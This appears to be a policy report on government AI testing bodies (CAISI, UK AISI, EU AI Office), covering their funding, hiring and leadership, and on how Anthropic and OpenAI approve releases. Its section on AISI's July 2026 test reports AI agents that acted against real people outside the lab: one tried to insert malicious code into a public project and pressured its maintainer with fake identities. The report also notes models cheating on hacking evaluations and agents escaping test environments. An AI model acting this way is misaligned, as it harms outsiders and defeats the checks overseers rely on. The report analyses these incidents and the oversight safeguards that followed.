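One of the first objections came from Ted Budd, a senator from North Carolina and, like the president, a Republican. He wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In the letter, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Senator Ted Budd's office, 2026), he argued that the DeepSeek study had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Members of Congress asked more questions in August. By November the centre was still not publishing, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about it.

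The halt also makes the staff's reputation harder to check, because without published evaluations outsiders have little to go on besides the testers' past work and careers. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI's testing may be less thorough, which would be unsurprising, since AISI has more than three times as many staff. But the companies write these documents, and CAISI may pass its findings to them or to other agencies in private.

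### Closer to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a 12 October report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The report did not name the three. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI. That would have been in April, the month Burns was removed. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

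Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press she hoped that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would make policy. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

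The events of June support both views. CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the order against Anthropic, and a White House official is more likely to ask for the testers' opinion before acting if they brief him directly. But one of the two people they would report to helped stop them from publishing. If the same official receives the findings and decides who else sees them, outsiders can't tell whether he followed or ignored them.

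Congress could largely remove this conflict by letting the staff brief the White House while also requiring a public summary of each evaluation. Without a rule like this, the centre's influence would depend on who holds two or three White House posts, which change hands often. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that David Sacks had already left his White House job by June and that his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. In November, the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year.

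### What a fully equipped centre would cost

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has made the most detailed estimate of what CAISI needs. It puts CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million of this, and the other $5 million is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. IFP estimates that a limited centre, able to run basic evaluations and write basic standards, would cost $26 million a year. A centre equipped to do everything in the AI Action Plan would cost $84 million.

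The estimate is mostly a count of people. IFP starts from the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees. The top step of its highest grade, GS-15, paid $195,200 in Washington in 2025. IFP multiplies this by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone, a ratio based on NIST's own accounts:

$195,200 × 1.8 = $351,360, or about $350,000 for each post.

It then works out how many people each group of tasks needs. For an equipped centre, the costs are:

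- $3.5 million to bring frontier AI experts into government
- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million to monitor AI progress and run the evaluations
- $10.2 million to share findings, work on international standards and deal with industry.

These come to $52 million, enough for roughly 150 people at $350,000 a post. Most of the remaining $32 million goes on leadership, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. At that rate per post, the current $15 million could pay for about 43 people if the centre bought nothing else.

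IFP's plan uses one salary for everybody, which IFP accepts is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. It wants the government to use special hiring powers to pay senior researchers more than the GS-15 maximum. Even so, the plan's extra money would mainly fund more posts at roughly the same pay, doing little to close the gap with company salaries. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wanted an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty". This is a sensible way to compete with employers who pay far more, but a centre that relies on short stays has to keep replacing its experts.

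A larger proposal, in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. It includes 80 to 150 technical staff and computers secure enough to prevent a foreign government from stealing a model's weights. IFP's figure falls within the range for annual running costs, but both groups are arguing for a bigger centre. IFP also compared its staffing figures with AISI's, so the similarity between its total and the British budget is unsurprising.

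Published comparisons with that budget vary quite a lot, partly because they start from different American figures.

| Source | US budget used | How the UK compares | UK budget this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | $10 million | About 10 times as much | About $100 million |
| ABC News | $10 million | About 8 times as much | About $80 million |
| Transformer | $15 million | Almost 6 times as much | Just under $90 million |

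The implied British budgets are fairly close. The UK spends roughly five to seven times as much as the US if the loan counts as American funding, and eight to ten times as much if it does not. The American figure that includes the loan is right for what CAISI could spend in fiscal year 2026. The figure without it is probably a better guide to CAISI's position since 1 October, because the loan covered only 2025 and 2026.

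IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK as a share of total government spending. That seems a poor target, because the cost of testing a model depends on the model and the risks, and does not rise with the size of a country's pension or defence budget.

### Bills before Congress

For fiscal year 2027 the president asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI, about what IFP's limited centre would cost. The administration prepared the request before Anthropic released the first Mythos model, which made the need for testing more obvious.

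Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has sponsored a bill, H.R. 9363, that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, less than the administration had requested. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the exact amount. Transformer's sources, discussing what appears to be the same bill, attribute the low figure to House rules that stop a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which is $20 million for CAISI. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress must still provide the money in a separate spending act.

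CAISI could also get money from within NIST. About 70% of NIST's $1.1 billion laboratory account is flexible, according to IFP, and NIST's leadership has considerable discretion over it. The $69 million gap between CAISI's 2026 funding and the cost of an equipped centre is about 6% of that account. Raman, CAISI's temporary head, therefore has some power to enlarge it, but only by taking money from the NIST laboratories he runs permanently.

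Legal status would make CAISI harder for a hostile administration to close and might help it recruit, since applicants could expect the centre to last. But legal status would not let the testers demand a model or block a release. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under the bill the centre could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

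A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and have it license outside auditors. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. The draft had little chance of passing before the midterm elections, partly because most Democrats disliked its limits on state AI laws.

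### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body to coordinate the government's work on AI. It will deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) names three other officials who share the leadership, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Scott Bessent.

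| Member | Post | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Corporate lawyer, head of the financial markets regulator, federal prosecutor |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Lawyer, solicitor general of Virginia |
| Emil Michael | Head of research and technology at the Pentagon | Senior executive at Uber |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the federal personnel office | Managing partner at a venture capital firm |
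| JD Vance | Vice President | Venture capitalist, senator |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury Secretary | Hedge fund manager |

Several of them know the technology business well, and Clayton has run a regulator, but none has been an AI researcher. That need not matter if they have good technical advisers, but the Force has no publicly known technical staff of its own and, according to Stan, no budget to hire any. The three CAISI officials due to move to the White House would be obvious candidates to advise it, but they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, who are not among the six members above. CAISI's testers could end up with a formal head at NIST, two informal heads at the White House and no direct channel to the body coordinating AI policy.

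The Force's lack of statutory authority probably matters less than it seems. In June, people with access to the president shaped the order against Anthropic whether or not they had legal power over exports. Several members also control agencies with real powers. The FTC can investigate companies, the Pentagon is a large customer, and Kupor's office helps set federal hiring rules, so he could make it easier for CAISI to recruit.

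Ferguson's two roles are harder to reconcile because the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments, while the Force is supposed to coordinate with AI companies. He might go easier on a company whose cooperation the Force needs, or a company under investigation might feel unable to refuse a request from the Force, even if complying is officially voluntary. Clayton's difficulty is finding enough time, since he, like Raman, took on the AI job soon after starting a much bigger one.

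Most of CAISI's problems would not show up in a count of its vacancies. Only the director's post is known to be vacant, and most of the difference between a $15 million centre and an $84 million one is posts that nobody has created. More money could create and fill those posts, but it would not oblige anyone to consult the people in them.

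## Hiring at the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute

Like CAISI, the EU AI Office and AISI need people who can test a frontier model and interpret the results. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and can fine companies, but it has struggled to hire. AISI, a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no power to issue fines but has built the larger technical team, partly by recruiting outside the normal civil service rules.

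### What each body can make a company do

The AI Office's enforcement powers over companies that supply general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The office can request information and documents, order a company to correct a breach and impose fines, according to the European Commission's recruitment notice *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The AI Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited uses of AI, and at €15 million or 3% for other breaches, according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. The lower cap applies to companies that break the rules on general-purpose models.

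Companies must also let the Office examine a model where necessary. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed this to a member of the European Parliament before the powers took effect. But the Office needs people who can use that access. If it fines a company for weak safeguards, it has to show that they are weak, and the company's engineers and lawyers will contest its tests.

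AISI, like CAISI, depends on companies' consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile this arrangement proved in September, when the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI lost early access for 17 days, and no British law required the companies to keep sharing their models.

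AISI has shown no wish to become a regulator. It said in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers and would contribute its expertise to voluntary standards. Its influence comes mainly from advice. Transformer reports that AISI's work informs British regulation and that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's computer security agency.

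### Staff, money and pay

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, according to Virkkunen. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the Commission planned to have that many when the Office began work in June 2024. In autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It seems to have grown by only about half that number since, although it may also have recruited people to replace staff who left.

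Many of these 140 people do not work on enforcement. The European Commission lists six units in the Office, including one for excellence in AI and robotics. Two of the six supervise companies, one for regulation and compliance and the other for AI safety, and together they had 71 staff in late July.

The AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Director AISI* lists about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical. In August 2025, AISI had reported about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. Either AISI lost a fifth of its staff while its technical team grew, or it counted differently, for example by including contractors in the earlier figure. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a total of about 100, which probably refers to technical staff only.

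| | EU AI Office | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140 in 2026 (more than 125 in 2025) | About 200 in 2026 (about 250 in 2025) |
| Technical staff | Most of the 40-plus people in the safety unit, and some in other units | More than 100 in 2026 (about 90 in 2025) |
| Budget | €46.5 million, in a comparison from 2025 | £66 million a year |
| Pay | About $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, with little tax | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and more for senior leaders |
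| Nationality | EU citizens only | Almost any nationality for technical posts; civil service rules for the rest |
| Time to hire | Several months | No published average; some posts are exempt from open competition |

The British budget figure, about $88 million, comes from the AI Security Institute's *About* page and is close to the amounts that American comparisons with CAISI imply. The EU figure is less reliable. Transformer took it from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and compared it with the £100 million that AISI had at the start, so the EU figure may not be an annual budget.

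The difference in pay narrows after tax. Someone on AISI's maximum salary of £145,000 keeps roughly £89,000, or about $119,000, after income tax and national insurance. The best-paid posts in the EU advertisements offered about $120,000, and EU staff pay much less tax. For some specialists, the EU AI Office may therefore pay about as well as AISI. Neither can match the leading AI companies, where technical staff can easily earn more than $1 million a year. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the EU salaries would be good in almost any other sector.

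AISI can vary specialists' pay more freely than the Commission, which has rigid pay scales. AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary for technical posts, while its other staff earn ordinary civil service pay. For example, the non-technical post advertised in the AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead* paid £54,415.

### How the rules narrow or widen the pool

In its July 2026 recruitment notice for the AI Office, the Commission expected to have about 40 contract posts during 2027 for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. Applicants had to express an interest by 8 September and also register with the European Personnel Selection Office, which runs recruitment for the EU institutions. When a post becomes available, officials search their database for the best matches and may invite those people to a multiple-choice test, an interview, or both.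 Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years.

A specialist who already has an offer from a company has little reason to go through this hiring process. Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute in Brussels, told Transformer that potential recruits had taken other jobs while the Office was still processing their applications.

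Every recruit to the EU AI Office must be a citizen of an EU country, know one EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory knowledge of a second. The citizenship rule excludes most of the world's AI researchers, including British ones since Brexit. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, called the pool of AI specialists with European nationality "very small" and said many of the most sought-after move to the United States for higher pay.

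The Office also faces pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any written rule requires this and thought it more likely to be an unspoken political wish. The effect of such a preference is hard to measure, but it could count against a strong applicant from a country that already has many staff there.

AISI can recruit almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor the visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, but security vetting is more restrictive. The clearances AISI most often mentions usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every post needs clearance, but a specialist who has just arrived from abroad may be able to test a model without being able to discuss it in a classified meeting. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser,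 raised this problem in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

AISI's biggest advantage is an exception to the law on civil service appointments. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition, but lets the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI told it in 2024 that the people it wanted to hire were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission tried out "Class Approvals", which let AISI recruit a small number of people within set limits on the type of role and selection method. When this went well, the Commission raised the limit on numbers, and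 it has since offered similar arrangements to other organisations.

AISI probably takes longer to hire than the industry norm of one week. Its technical applicants submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments, and attend two to four interviews.

Open competition helps to prevent patronage (filling posts on the basis of personal or political ties), so AISI's exception carries a risk. The regulator tries to limit that risk by requiring technical and behavioural interviews, monitoring how AISI uses the approvals and publishing the exceptions it grants for senior posts. The interviews are probably the best protection, because a well-connected candidate who cannot do the work should struggle with them. Wallich said that two ordinary safeguards, removing applicants' names and using standardised panels, can make it harder to recognise people with rare technical skills.

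### Two senior posts at the AI Office

Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser, who helps evaluate general-purpose models, closed in December 2024. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*, CFG, the think tank that compared the budgets, urged the Commission to look beyond its own institutions, arguing that they were very unlikely to employ anyone with the necessary expertise. The post was still vacant in autumn 2025, after the rules for general-purpose models had come into force. By late July 2026, Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, had the job, which Politis calls chief scientific adviser. He can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, which had only recently met for the first time.

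The safety unit also had no head in autumn 2025, and it is unclear whether the Commission has appointed one since. Virkkunen's reply to the parliament, as reported by Agence Europe, covered the unit's size and its staff's backgrounds but not who leads it. The unit attracted good people despite the vacancy. Its first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI, so at least some specialists will accept the pay and wait for the hiring procedure to finish.

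### National authorities

The AI Office supervises AI systems whose supplier also makes the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers EU institutions. National authorities supervise the rest, so they will decide whether much of the AI software used by hospitals, employers and banks complies with the AI Act.

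The Act gave the 27 member states until August 2025 to name their authorities. It is unclear how many have done so and how many of those authorities have enough staff. Politis's account of a Commission official's press briefing in late July 2026 covered the authorities' duties but not their readiness. Even a complete list of authorities would be weak evidence of adequate staffing, because a government can give the job to its telecoms or data protection regulator without hiring anyone.

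Recent changes to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, gave national authorities more time to prepare for their hardest task, assessing high-risk systems. Rules for standalone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for high-risk AI inside products that other laws already regulate, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. National authorities therefore have less immediate need for people who can assess these systems. But if recruitment takes as long in national capitals as it does in Brussels, an authority that wants experienced staff by December 2027 has to start hiring early in 2027.

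The authorities already have other work. Bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025. On 2 December 2026 the EU added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. Chatbots and AI-generated images must also meet transparency rules.

The EU is also moving some of the work from national capitals to Brussels. According to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, the AI Office planned to hire 53 more people, partly to centralise enforcement. The 40 contract posts may be part of that plan. Centralising could reduce duplication, since 27 national authorities would otherwise each need someone who understands the same chatbot. But it does not increase the number of specialists, because the Office and the national authorities will mostly be looking for the same people in Europe.

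### AISI's leaders and their ties to government

AISI's leaders have mostly come from AI companies, universities and the intelligence services. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor who invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. In mid-2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team and was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had come from Google DeepMind.

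Beaumont and Leung gave AISI direct links to the intelligence services and the prime minister, which CAISI lacked when the White House was deciding what to do about Fable 5. But these links depended on particular people, and Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a unit in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. The government said it would appoint another prime ministerial adviser "in due course".

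Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that Ollie Ilott will lead the Taskforce. He was previously the senior official for emerging technology and AI in AISI's department, so he should know AISI's work well. With him and Leung there, AISI still has a route to the prime minister, though a less direct one than when its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's adviser.

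Other senior staff have changed too. AISI's careers page now lists Irving as its former chief scientist. In June AISI advertised for a permanent director, who would run policy, national security and operations and lead the institute as an equal with a chief research officer. It also advertised the second post (AI Security Institute, *Chief Research Officer*). By the end of November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In the autumn, AISI was still inviting people to express an interest in becoming research director.

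There is less evidence on how long ordinary staff stay. The New York Times found that many had turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars, and that some called their time at AISI a "tour of duty", which suggests they do not expect to spend their whole career there. The hiring exceptions may encourage short stays. Gisela Stuart, who heads the Civil Service Commission, told departments that initial approvals last for up to two years (Stuart (2024)). Wallich, who now works for a non-profit, said that the British civil service's rigid promotion structures can frustrate people. Despite any departures, AISI's technical team grew between 2025 and 2026.

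Losing senior people is probably a greater risk for AISI than losing testers. It can replace a tester with another good researcher, but few people have both worked at a frontier company and earned the trust of ministers and intelligence officials.

### The July 2026 test

AISI usually advises the people who make critical decisions, but when it tests a model it makes some of them itself, including how much freedom to give the model. In late July 2026, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The models had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the companies' misuse filters. In 10 runs, AI agents acted against real people and organisations outside the laboratory. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

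The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI published its account in August in its *Incident Report* (2026).

The report does not name the person who approved the test conditions. It describes internet access and disabled filters as deliberate choices that were standard in AISI's hacking tests, because testers want to know the most a model can do. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Staff may therefore have continued an old arrangement without anyone making a new decision about Mythos 5, the model responsible for 17 of the 19 actions AISI recorded.

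Lack of expertise is not a convincing explanation. On 21 July, a week before it discovered the incident, AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, according to its blog's list of publications. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, and AISI says it did not expect behaviour this severe. Still, the finding was a good reason to reconsider whether the models needed unrestricted internet access.

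The procedure did not require anyone to review the old judgement when a much more capable model arrived, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. AISI had an interim director that summer while it recruited a permanent one, who would be responsible for its security and risk management, according to the job advertisement. There is no evidence that having an interim director contributed to the mistake.

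AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. Monitoring must be able to block an agent's actions during the test. Designers must assume that a model may go beyond its task, and check that it can complete the task as intended. By 1 October AISI had made these changes and could resume most testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI also said it had worked with the NCSC to improve how it makes decisions about risk. In August it was still settling the scope of an independent review with METR.

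The new rule on internet access is the most important change for decision-making because it forces somebody to reconsider the risk. It will work best if a named person outside the testing team has to accept or reject the justification. Testers have a legitimate interest in realistic conditions, so they are poorly placed to decide alone how much risk outsiders should bear.

AISI handled the aftermath better than the US Commerce Department handled its order against Anthropic. AISI admitted a mistake and explained its reasons within weeks, though it did not say who was responsible. The AI Office will have to make similar choices, since its technology specialists will also test models for dangerous abilities.

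### Do hiring rules explain the difference?

Hogarth told Transformer that AISI's founders deliberately freed it from much of the government's bureaucracy, and there is good evidence that this helped. Leung has credited the recruitment exception with allowing AISI to compete for specialists. Candidates for the AI Office gave up waiting, and at least two AI Office staff moved to AISI in 2025. The nationality rules also favour AISI, since a French engineer can apply to both bodies but an Indian or British engineer can apply only to AISI.

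Funding explains more of the difference in size. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the AI Office's compliance and safety units needed at least 200 people. They had 71 in July 2026, and will have about 111 if the Commission fills all 40 of the new posts and nobody leaves. Faster recruitment would not supply the other 89 people, because their posts have not been created. Even the 40 new posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. CAISI also has much less money and fewer staff than AISI. But funding does not explain why the AI Office took so long to appoint a scientific adviser to a post that already existed.

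The kind of work may also affect which institution candidates choose. AISI's researchers can concentrate on advanced models, while the AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, many of them legal or administrative. Scientists who want to publish research will probably prefer AISI, but those who want companies to be required to act on their findings now have a stronger reason to choose the AI Office, particularly after the White House showed how easily AISI could lose early access to models.

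Location also favours AISI. According to Pal, European specialists who stay in Europe often choose London, Paris or Amsterdam over Brussels. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a group of British firms and think tanks working on AI testing that has grown up around AISI. A researcher in London can therefore change jobs without moving. Because of the citizenship rule, the AI Office cannot recruit British staff from these organisations, even if they are willing to move.

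Hiring rules therefore seem to explain the delays and the narrow pool of candidates better than they explain the number of staff. Basic pay is probably the weakest explanation for the difference between the two bodies, because their take-home salaries can be close. The 40 contract posts will provide some better evidence in 2027, because the Commission is adding money while keeping its citizenship requirement and selection procedure. If it fills them quickly with strong specialists, the main constraint was a shortage of funded posts. If the posts are funded but stay empty, the hiring rules will be harder to defend, though the location could still be part of the problem.

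## Who approves releases inside the leading AI companies

CAISI and AISI can test a frontier model, but executives at the company that built it decide whether to release it. At OpenAI the chief executive makes the final decision, and at Anthropic the chief executive shares it with one colleague. Staff first assess the risks in writing, and directors can intervene, though usually only after the executives have decided. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, an internal forum approves releases, but the company's safety framework does not list the forum's members.

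| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the risk assessment | Staff experts | Staff, in separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Not specified, though internal and external experts contribute |
| Review it | Other staff and, usually, trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Sign | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Chief executive or someone he designates | Launch Review forum |
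| Overrule | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one type of case and otherwise hear afterwards | Board can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can delay a release | Not specified |

### Anthropic's two signatures

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model the company has released, and any internal model that could pose much greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. Staff experts write the report and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer (RSO) then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

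Anthropic does not time its reports to model releases. If it releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving the relevant training and release decisions.

The board and the Trust must approve a report if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. For example, the executives would need this approval if they relied heavily on the argument that models like Anthropic's create a high risk across the industry, but that Anthropic adds little to it because rivals already sell similar ones. The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role, and the executives who sign the report would lose the final decision if it did.

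Marginal risk became important because Anthropic gave up a stricter rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It replaced that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors, and it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

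Anthropic published five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Executives therefore have a lot of influence over the rules they apply to themselves, although not every change has favoured them. The April revision let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

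Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over as RSO in October 2024. He was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University and led early research on how models improve with more data and computing power. Few people are better able to judge a capability test. But he and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, are both founders of the company, which has filed to sell shares to the public. The policy allows both signatures to come from people with a stake in the company.

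The Trust is supposed to supply that independence. Its members have no financial interest in Anthropic, and in 2023 the company expected them to elect a majority of its board within four years. The first five trustees included Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, and Paul Christiano. The other three ran charities or non-profits. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joined in 2025. The Trust has had members who understood AI risk well, but Christiano, its leading technical expert, left in 2024 for the US government institute that became CAISI, which also needed his expertise. The directors the Trust chose in 2024 and 2025, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent and Reed Hastings of Netflix, are experienced technology executives rather than specialists in AI safety.

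Anthropic's staff provide another check. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, so a large group of qualified people can see the evidence, though they have no vote on releases. Any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, and reports about the RSO can go to a board member.

### OpenAI's advisers and the chief executive

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A "High" capability could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and a "Critical" one could open an unprecedented route. Before a release, staff test the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how someone could cause severe harm with the model, how well the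 protections work, and how much risk remains.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend release, ask for more testing, or conclude that the safeguards are too weak. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides and accepts any remaining risk. Company leaders appoint the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, so leaders can decline to reappoint an adviser who objects too often. Leaders can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework.

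The board can reverse the decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can also delay a release until the company resolves a safety concern, according to OpenAI (2025). OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, after breaking up an earlier safety team and angering employees (Morris, 2024). Altman was one of the directors who first led it, so he helped supervise his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

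European law has given another OpenAI board a role in oversight. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal compliance, makes the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for overseeing the most serious risks for EU purposes. Material changes to the framework go to them and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The foundation is the non-profit that controls the company. The Irish directors could matter if the EU AI Office investigates a release, because their company is responsible for following the EU's code of practice. It is much less clear that they could stop a release that Altman had approved.

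### The board that dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. Investors could not outvote the board because it belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business.

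Their decision lasted less than five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees stood to gain from a planned employee share sale that the crisis put at risk. The directors never gave a detailed public explanation, which made it hard for anyone outside the boardroom to take their side. Altman returned, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

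The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but most of OpenAI's value was in what its employees knew, and they could take that knowledge to Microsoft. A board in that position needs enough of its staff to accept the decision to keep the company running. These directors might have won that acceptance if they had shown the staff their evidence. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, concluded that the dismissal came from a loss of trust and not from concerns about product safety. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

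The new board had more business and government experience. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, also joined. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board with three new directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann (who had run the Gates Foundation), Nicole Seligman (a lawyer and former Sony executive) and Fidji Simo (then head of the delivery company Instacart). Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined in June. The board had no machine learning researcher from Sutskever's departure until Kolter joined in August.

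These directors could probably survive a dispute with staff better than their predecessors, because investors and employees know most of them as experienced managers. That does not mean they would be more willing to start one. Anthropic's Trust could face the same problem if its directors tried to stop a release that most employees wanted.

### Pay and turnover in OpenAI's safety posts

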